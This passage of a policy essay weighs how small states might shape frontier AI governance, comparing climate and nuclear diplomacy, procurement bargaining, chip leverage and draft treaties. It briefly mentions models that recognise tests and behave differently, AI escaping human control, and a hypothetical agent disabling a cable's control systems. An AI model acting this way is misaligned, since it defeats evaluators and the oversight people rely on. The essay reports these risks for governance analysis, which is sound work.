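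A limit on harm could also leave out small countries. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Tuvalu's annual economic output is about $60 million, so an AI failure could cost the country a year's output and still fall far below the threshold if few people were hurt. Small states could reasonably ask for a definition that measures damage against the size of the victim's economy, which larger states would have little reason to think of themselves.

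### What the scientists have offered so far

Two international groups of scientists now assess AI for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other. The first writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and which reached its second edition in 2026. The report is a useful guide to how developers manage risk, and it compares a dozen safety frameworks. But it found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before a model comes out. It also found too little evidence on ways to measure how severe, common or near the emerging risks are.

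The UN's Panel reaches a similar view, reporting that developers set their own risk thresholds "without standardized evaluation or external verification" and that companies largely design the tests of their own models. Tests also stop being useful quickly. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Some models may also recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, a problem that temperature records don't have.

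The Panel could not reach a confident conclusion about engineered pandemics. It found that AI is lowering the expertise people need to work with dangerous biological agents, but that scientists don't understand well how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic.

A small mission in New York can cite the report without hiring its own experts. The co-chairs called it a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. But the report lacks a comparison like the one between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, which gave the islands a scientific reason to prefer the lower limit.

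Small states could ask the Panel to assess where to set a limit for frontier AI, as the islands asked for an assessment in the climate talks. The Panel may issue briefs on particular subjects between its annual reports, and its members say they are ready to take on tasks from UN member states. They have mentioned possible briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but not on such a limit. The United Nations says the Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, so a request would have to come soon to influence it. The Panel might also conclude that no limit is yet defensible.

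### Innocent, but not first in line

Small islands had talked about their vulnerability for years, as Bishop and colleagues note, but the argument gained its moral force from climate change, which the islands had hardly caused.

Most small states can make only half of this argument about AI. They can say that they do not train the models that create the danger, but not that they would suffer more than other countries in a catastrophe. If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, the United States would be in as much danger as Tonga. A small island might even do better than a large country in a pandemic. Tuvalu, for example, closed its borders and had no outbreak of COVID-19 until late 2022.

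Small states are more exposed to failures that a larger country could absorb. Tonga lost its only international internet cable to a volcanic eruption in January 2022 and waited about five weeks for repairs. An AI agent that disabled the cable's control systems could cause a similar outage. The Panel considers the developing world especially exposed because it relies on foreign software and has little capacity to recover. It also reports that models give unsafe answers more often in languages with little digital text.

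These are good reasons to ask for help and early warning. They are less suited to shaming a government, because large countries such as Indonesia or Nigeria could give most of the same reasons. Small states also have no image of harm from AI comparable to a map that shows a country disappearing under the sea.

### One demand among 108 countries

AOSIS had divisions, but rising seas threatened something important in every member. Even Singapore has estimated that protecting its coasts could cost S$100 billion over a century.

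With AI, by contrast, the companies developing the technology are investing in small states such as Singapore. In May 2026 Singapore announced a partnership in which OpenAI committed more than S$300 million to the country's AI industry, training and public services. Nvidia said it would open a research lab there, and Google expanded its work with the government under a new National AI Partnership, according to IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026). Singapore also updated its guidance on AI agents with contributions from more than 50 organisations, including Google and Amazon's cloud business, and contrasted this approach with top-down regulation.

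Despite Singapore's ties to the companies, its foreign minister named the loss of human control as a major risk five months later and asked for guardrails. A government that works with OpenAI every week may learn things that a distant critic would not. But Singapore would have to think hard before leading the Forum of Small States in a campaign for limits that OpenAI and Google opposed.

Other members have different interests. The United Arab Emirates is home to the Falcon models, and Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies. Fiji has neither and might most want cheap access to AI. Guterres gave the Geneva Dialogue four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Small states already agree only on capacity, and asking for it doesn't limit what any developer does.

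The most promising common demand is probably a duty to tell a foreign government when an AI system has entered its computers. Singapore could support that without giving up its partnerships, and a country with three cybersecurity officers would benefit even more than Singapore would. But the duty would not slow the development of a dangerous model, so it is a much smaller demand than the 1.5°C limit was.

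### Allies and borrowed experts

The islands gained influence when African and Asian countries, and later the EU and the United States, supported their goal. Small states also have many possible allies on AI. The Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. About 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and China. Canada and Brazil are therefore in some ways closer to Rwanda's position than to that of the United States, and under several proposals such middle powers would act together.

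Small states have no special claim to lead on frontier AI. In the climate talks, other countries needed the islands because nobody else could speak with the same authority about losing their land to rising seas. But larger countries such as Canada also depend on American AI and can speak about that dependence themselves. And many of the larger developing countries would rather have investment than limits on developers.

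Expertise is easier to find for frontier AI than it was for the islands. AOSIS got help from lawyers in London and later from climate scientists in Germany. Researchers have already published draft articles, definitions and inspection plans that any small state seeking a treaty on frontier AI could use, and many of these researchers would gladly join a delegation.

Small states would still lack some of the evidence about frontier AI. Climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide from a mountain in Hawaii without the cooperation of oil companies. Independent AI researchers can test a public model, but developers decide how much outsiders see of unreleased models, training data and internal incidents. The Panel reports that even government experts mostly receive the test results that companies choose to share.

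### Who controls the activity

The governments at a COP have the means to cut emissions when they agree to do so. Private companies burn much of the world's fossil fuel, but governments can tax that fuel and close coal plants, and some, such as Saudi Arabia's, run their country's oil company.

Governments have similar legal power over AI developers, and the EU, California and New York have begun to use it. But private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Panel, and they make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and release. Anthropic dropped cyber-attacks from its list of thresholds by revising a company document, whereas countries would need years of talks to make a comparable change to a treaty.

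A government can also permanently lose control of a model once its developer publishes the weights, because no later law can recall the copies. The condition still holds in part, because the United States could restrict what its companies train and publish next. For now it prefers voluntary promises, so a small state that persuaded every government at the UN might still have no commitment from the companies.

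### How much time is left

It took the islands 25 years from founding AOSIS to get a treaty that mentioned 1.5°C. They could recover from their loss in Copenhagen because the next review used the same temperature scale.

Small states may not have time to be so patient on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate its own research range from 2028 to 2033. By the earliest of those dates, the UN would only just have finished reviewing its Global Digital Compact. Other forecasters think AI that matches people at most work is still decades away, and if they are right, small states have time to build a bloc.

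The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If the trend continued for 28 months, about as long as the International Court of Justice took over its climate opinion, AI systems could complete such tasks 16 to 128 times as long as today's.

Delay could also make compute, the best available measure, useless for an AI agreement. *The Closing Window* warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if training methods improved until a single consumer graphics card could produce a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could still count emissions after 30 years of failed climate talks, but they might have nothing practical to count after ten years without an agreement on AI.

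A serious AI incident could speed up negotiations, as Pakistan's floods did for the loss and damage fund. It might equally lead a few governments to act on their own.

### The case that AI is easier

A point-by-point comparison with climate may be too pessimistic, because small states have two advantages on AI that the islands never had on climate. One is that very few organisations have to change. Nearly every farm, factory and household contributes to climate change, but according to the Panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Frontier training also needs thousands of specialised chips, and several steps in making them are each dominated by a single company. Inspectors would find a large data centre far more easily than millions of exhaust pipes.

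The other advantage is that AI endangers powerful states too. A rich country can survive the loss of Tuvalu, and its leaders can tell themselves that they will adapt to a warmer climate, but they couldn't adapt to an AI system that escaped everyone's control. A government that took this danger seriously would restrain its AI developers for its own sake, and small states wouldn't need to make a moral appeal.

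Some AI developers have publicly warned about the dangers of their own product, which few oil executives did in 1990. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Governments exposed to a danger don't necessarily agree to remove it. The nuclear powers have been able to destroy one another for decades and still have their weapons. American and Chinese leaders may each fear that the other side will cheat, and they may not believe the forecasts. Still, small states could become safer without gaining any leverage if Washington and Beijing reached an agreement for their own reasons.

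### A treaty run by two

The same facts suggest that the two governments could write that agreement without anyone else's help. The most detailed draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

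Their draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would track AI chips and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also restrict some AI research, because better methods could make up for less computation.

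An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. The two must agree on every new measure, and each can veto proposals from the technical body that runs the inspections. They also appoint that body's director-general and pay for its regular budget. They may invite other countries of their choice to join their discussions. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to add states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. Fiji would not qualify, but the Netherlands might, because its company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories can't do without.

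Keeping the group small is sensible because someone will have to lower the limits often and quickly if training methods keep improving. In an emergency, the draft lets the director-general lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the Council must approve the change. A conference in which any of 190 countries could object would be too slow. The consensus rule that gave the islands some power in the climate talks could make a limit on AI unworkable.

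Small states would still have to follow the rules. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join, since a halt would fail if a developer could move somewhere else. They propose attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions where necessary. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chip-making technology that could let them develop superintelligence unsupervised. Rwanda could still train small models without permission, but it would have to let inspectors into a national computing centre of any size. It could not stop the United States and China if they later agreed to raise the limit on training.

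Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty they propose, and a proposal from one research group is weak evidence of what the United States or China will do. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 is a very modest step by comparison, though it too excludes all other countries. For a small state that takes catastrophic risk seriously, a treaty like MIRI's might still be better than taking part in talks that never limit anything.

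Nuclear weapons offer a more encouraging but limited precedent. In 1958 Ireland, with fewer than three million people, proposed that the UN take up the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the draft. But they wanted nearly every other country to sign, so in return they had to offer access to peaceful nuclear technology and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Marshall Islands later tried to bring the disarmament promise before a court, but failed.

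## What other means of pressure do small states have over frontier AI?

Small states could buy AI together, restrict physical inputs such as chips, convene scientists, write treaties without the great powers, or work with larger countries. Buying together is the most practical option and could get them better terms for using AI. Control over chips or data centres could do more to change how companies develop AI, but only a handful of the Forum's 108 members have such control.

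### Bargaining with suppliers

Mohamed Shareef, in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, draws on his years as a chief information officer and then a minister of state in the Maldives. He argues that a small state buying an AI system can't have all three kinds of sovereignty at once: individual, national and technical. Individual sovereignty means citizens can understand and contest an automated decision. National sovereignty means the government can set its digital policy without a foreign supplier dictating it. Technical sovereignty means the government can inspect and change the systems it runs.

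His example is a biometric identity system. A small state would like one that serves every citizen, makes surveillance impossible, runs on algorithms its own staff can audit, and costs less than $500,000. No company sells such a system. The state may have only two credible bidders, and neither will change its product for so small a contract.

In *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox*, his slides for the paper behind the article, Shareef (2026) claims more cautiously that strengthening one kind of sovereignty tends to weaken another unless the government builds in safeguards. This fits his evidence better, because reviewing 14 island strategies and consulting practitioners in the Maldives, Tonga and Papua New Guinea can show that the problem is common but not that it is unavoidable. The paper won first prize at a peer-reviewed conference in July 2026, according to ITU (2026).

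Shareef wants island states to pool their auditors and bargain through the Caribbean Community, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Indian Ocean Commission. Many island regulators have between one and five specialists, so none could audit a frontier model alone. He lists five requirements for suppliers and the governments that use their systems:

- tamper-evident logs of automated decisions
- human review, typically within 72 hours
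- storage of citizens' data at home, with a copy of the model in the hands of a third party
- a list of the components and subcontractors behind each product
- at least 30 days' notice before a model changes

According to Shareef, requiring suppliers to give notice before they replace a chatbot's model is one of the requirements that small states can impose only after they gain market power. Governments could add the logs and human review now, because these need less from the supplier.

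Governments in the eastern Caribbean have pooled their orders for medicines since 1986 and pay less than they would separately. But they can switch suppliers, because many of the medicines they buy are generics made by several factories. A government that wants a frontier model has only a few companies to choose from, and they may all refuse the same contract clause.

If a regional contract required notice, the supplier would have to treat these customers differently, but this would not affect which models the company trains.

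### What a joint refusal would cost a developer

Small states could also threaten to stop buying altogether. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, and each country's share of that revenue equals its share of world GDP. On rough figures for 2024, AOSIS members produce about 0.9% of world GDP and Forum members about 7%, so they would account for about $450 million and $3.5 billion of the developer's revenue, respectively.

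| Who refuses | Share of world GDP | Revenue at stake | Time to grow it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOSIS without Singapore | 0.4% | $200 million | 1 day |
| AOSIS | 0.9% | $450 million | 2 days |
| Forum of Small States | 7% | $3.5 billion | 16 days |

The last column assumes that the developer's revenue from everyone else grows fivefold in a year, which is roughly the recent pace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the growth in revenues from frontier models at more than 400% in a year. No company can keep that up for long, but even if revenue only doubled each year, the developer would replace the whole Forum's business in about 38 days.

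Revenue depends on how many people and companies use AI and can pay for it, which GDP measures only roughly. A developer probably earns more from Singapore and less from Haiti than this method suggests. Ireland's GDP also includes large profits that foreign companies book there. Few governments could stop their citizens from using a chatbot. If only public bodies refused, and they made an eighth of all purchases, the Forum's $3.5 billion would fall to about $440 million.

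The threat would also depend on the Forum's richest members. Switzerland, Sweden, Ireland, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Austria, Norway and Denmark produce more than half of the members' combined economic output, and several of them are trying to attract AI companies.

A much larger group might have more effect. In *The Awareness Gap*, Anton Leicht suggests that investors would fund less ambitious AI projects if much of the world adopted rules that slowed AI's spread. He adds that the United States and China would still have their home markets, which might be enough to sustain further progress. If the Forum alone refused, its members would probably get a meeting with the company but go without the tools their ministers went to Geneva to request.

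### Chips and data centres

Most of the AI chips billed to Singapore are shipped elsewhere. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, reported that customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%. Customers use the city mainly to handle invoices, and they could do that from another office if Singapore made it difficult.

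Singapore can still investigate where the chips go. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use certain servers. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips under American export controls, went from Singapore to Malaysia. Such investigations can change what traders do, but in ways Washington already wants.

Small states' means of pressure might become more valuable under an international limit on AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each member to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against the development of superintelligence outside the treaty. Inspectors would also have to find AI chips, and customs records from a trading hub such as Singapore would help them. Singapore would therefore have something to offer if the United States and China ever negotiated such a system,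 but its help would hardly be enough to bring them to the table.

Singapore also makes about a tenth of the world's chips, but few of them are processors for training AI. In January 2025 the American company Micron began building a $7 billion plant there to package high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Only two other companies make this memory on a large scale, so Singapore's government could cause a shortage by stopping the plant. But doing so would damage the reputation for reliability that brought chipmakers to Singapore.

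Austria and Switzerland, also Forum members, have less obvious positions in the supply chain. IMS Nanofabrication, in Vienna, builds machines that write the master patterns for the most advanced chips. VAT, in Switzerland, makes most of the vacuum valves that chip factories use. Factories would struggle to replace either supplier quickly. But an embargo would put Austria's own industry at risk, and Intel, an American company, has been the main owner of IMS since 2016. Leicht calls Dutch export controls on ASML's chip-making machines a possible "desperation move", and an Austrian or Swiss embargo would fit that description too.

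Data centres are easier to replace than specialised factories. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 until early 2022 because they used so much electricity, and operators expanded in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia. If a small state refused to host frontier training, the developer would probably lose some time but train its models in another country.

The United Arab Emirates has more energy and land to offer. In 2025 it announced a campus of up to five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the first users. A developer that came to rely on the campus would have to take the Emirates' interests into account. But the campus needs American chips, which require export licences from Washington, so the United States would have more leverage over the Emirates than the Emirates would have over OpenAI.

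Of these means, only control of physical inputs could let a small state directly change a developer's conduct, as Iceland changed Britain's, but Fiji and Lesotho have nothing comparable to withhold.

### Singapore as a convener

Singapore has also brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on what safety research the world needs. On 26 April 2025 it hosted a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, had drafted a list of priorities, drawing on the International AI Safety Report and on research plans from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. They then revised it over several rounds of comments to find points on which researchers broadly agreed.

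The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which covers three areas of technical research:

- **Risk assessment** is about measuring what models can do and how likely they are to cause harm.
- **Development** is about specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification.
- **Control** is about monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong.

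The contributors left out policy research and took part as individuals, so the document did not bind their employers. They looked for research that rivals could share without losing much, as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Their first example was carefully defined risk thresholds. An agreed threshold would also give small states something to campaign for.

Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Few AI safety meetings attract all of these companies.

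The 2026 Singapore Consensus added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also calls for tests that still work when a model recognises them, and for clear red lines on loss of control.

A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents. Under "least privilege", an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. Under "traceable identity", others can find out whose agent it is. Both principles might have helped with the Australian breach.

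The contributors describe the main report as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, and say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. They believe better research will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Singapore can invite OpenAI and Alibaba to the same meeting, but it can't make either company adopt what the participants agree on.

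Singapore has also helped to run joint tests of AI models. In one exercise, Singapore, Japan and other members of the international network of safety institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili. They found that safeguards tended to work slightly less well outside English. In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led those for cybersecurity. The institutes did not need special access from a developer for the language tests because anyone could download the models, but they would need it to test an unreleased frontier model.

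This work has helped set the agenda for researchers, and it could affect an agreed text if standards bodies adopt the principles for agents. It's hard to point to a model that a developer changed or held back because of it. The work has also been more Singapore's achievement than that of small states in general. Neither edition lists a contributor from an institution in any other AOSIS member.

### Two ways to write a treaty

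Ireland's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons began badly. In October 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked a committee of the UN General Assembly to vote on a paragraph that recognised the danger. It passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained, and Aiken withdrew the rest of his draft resolution.

He returned each year with new wording. The Soviet Union abstained in 1959 and the United States in 1960, and he did not have a version that both supported until December 1961. It called on nuclear states not to give others control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and on the rest not to make or acquire any. These two promises became the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

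The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably changed how states behaved. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. American alliances and pressure account for part of the difference. Ireland put the subject on the agenda early and found wording that the superpowers could accept. It also asked little of them, because they could keep their own weapons while everyone else promised not to get any.

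Non-nuclear states took the opposite approach in 2017, when they negotiated a complete ban without waiting for the nuclear powers. Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva, Elayne Whyte Gómez, chaired the talks, and Austria and Ireland were among the leading supporters. The conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 after 50 countries had ratified it.

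The non-nuclear states got almost exactly the text they wanted, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or given up a weapon because of it. Supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable. In January 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said it would stop investing in companies that make them, citing changing attitudes in society, including internationally. The companies still had governments as customers, however.

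If countries that can't build superintelligence banned it, the results would probably be similar. Small states could write the ban quickly and use it to put pressure on investors, while OpenAI and DeepSeek carried on as before.

A campaign like Ireland's for the Non-Proliferation Treaty would start with a goal the United States and China share, such as keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists. It would have a better chance of changing conduct, but it might leave both countries free to build those models themselves. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty limits a threat that already exists, whereas they want to prevent superintelligence from existing at all. For that aim, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) prefers the model of a defensive military alliance, in which former rivals unite against an urgent common threat. This model fits the danger better, but it needs the strongest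 states from the start, which leaves less room for a small state to lead as Ireland did under Frank Aiken.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Small states could also work with middle powers, which have no frontier developer but have some hold over markets, supply chains or rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what such places have done so far. Its sample includes the European Union, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, as well as three members of the Forum: Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

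A study of twenty jurisdictions looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22% of the provisions it found are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. Ten of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

The three Forum members show how uneven the coverage is. Singapore has 27 provisions, but its framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a seriousness threshold that it doesn't define. The Emirates have 32 provisions, but none on reporting serious incidents. Switzerland has a single relevant instrument, which contains only prohibitions.

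Most of these rules apply to organizations that use AI, such as banks, online platforms and public agencies, and few apply to the companies that build the models. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or something similar, but almost none has the power to act on what it finds. The EU's AI Office is an exception.

The study is a working draft and not entirely clear about South Korea. According to its abstract, only the EU legally requires developers to test their models, but according to a later section, South Korea also imposes binding duties to assess and evaluate them. Companies can also feel more pressure than formal law imposes. One interviewee told the researchers that companies in Japan treat guidance from a ministry as an order.

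Schwab and colleagues suggest that a small state could fairly cheaply keep a database of serious AI incidents, using the same categories of harm as the EU, and share it with the EU's AI Office. That office can demand information from a developer, test its model, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Vanuatu, for example, could supply evidence for these decisions, although it has no power to make them.

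It is less certain that European rules would also protect people in Vanuatu. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing arguments. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just give Europeans more documentation. The other is that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, so a company would have to pay extra to produce a less safe version for other markets. The second argument is stronger for training and safety testing, while the first applies to reports and warnings, which a company can easily send to some governments and not others.

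### An agreement to force the superpowers to stop

The most ambitious proposal for middle powers is in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025). The paper argues that countries outside the race currently have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty once it has superintelligence. This "Vassal's Wager", as the paper calls it, also depends on the superpower not losing control of the AI.

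One proposal is a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a country then continued with dangerous research, members would impose targeted sanctions, then broader embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would set the penalty for each step in advance and act together, so that no member faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, treating the research as equivalent to an armed attack.

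The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of the world's population. AOSIS has less than 1% of each. The whole Forum has 7% of world GDP, only about a third of the economic threshold. On rough figures, the EU and India together could pass both thresholds without any AOSIS members.

This would be real leverage if it worked. But its members would have to stay united while the United States offered each of them a better deal. The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau would be especially exposed, because they rely on the United States for defence and receive about $7 billion from it over 20 years. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that economic isolation might no longer deter a superpower that thought superintelligence was near. By claiming self-defence, small states would then have committed themselves to a conflict they could not fight or control.

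### Leicht's objection

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that trying to influence American AI development from abroad is a mistake. He calls the proposal by Amadori and colleagues honest about what such influence would take, but politically impossible, because each member would gain a lot by defecting. He also thinks ordinary domestic regulation would fail. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the American government to intervene.

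Leicht adds that trying does harm, because American opponents of regulation can dismiss AI safety as a European import, and open talk of constraining the United States makes even modest treaties harder to reach. He says governments also distrust advisers who want them to use their scarce influence on a global cause. He would rather have safety advocates help middle powers defend themselves against misuse and cope with economic disruption. Leicht and Ball (2026) make a related case for adoption in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in putting frontier AI to good use in government and the economy.

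Schwab and colleagues reply that these countries have mostly done what Leicht recommends, since the great majority of their rules already concern how people use AI. This weakens his criticism of current policy but supports his view of what governments can do. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are exceptions. They have drafted laws that would impose demanding duties on developers, though none has passed.

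Another reply is that national interest and global safety overlap. Anthonio Oladimeji, in an online discussion of Leicht's essay, argued that a Nigerian official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians better and contribute more at the ITU. The same is true of a Samoan official, and training one official is a far smaller commitment than joining a trade embargo.

Others think middle powers should work with the United States rather than against it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) describes their two options as alignment and coordination. An essay in Forethought's newsletter argues for alignment, in which countries such as Japan and Britain would help the United States compete with China and ask for a share of the benefits in return.

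A few small states also have something that the United States needs. The American army tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. This probably gives the country less leverage than Iceland had with Keflavík, because the United States has secured its rights at Kwajalein until 2066 and pays for much of what the Marshallese government does.

Leicht's warning about wasted influence therefore applies differently to small states, most of which have little influence over Washington but do have aid, visas and trade to lose. Requiring suppliers to report incidents would risk much less than trying to stop American companies from training new models. Australia obtained a promise of immediate notification from OpenAI without a sanction or an embargo, and a small state could ask for the same promise in its next contract.
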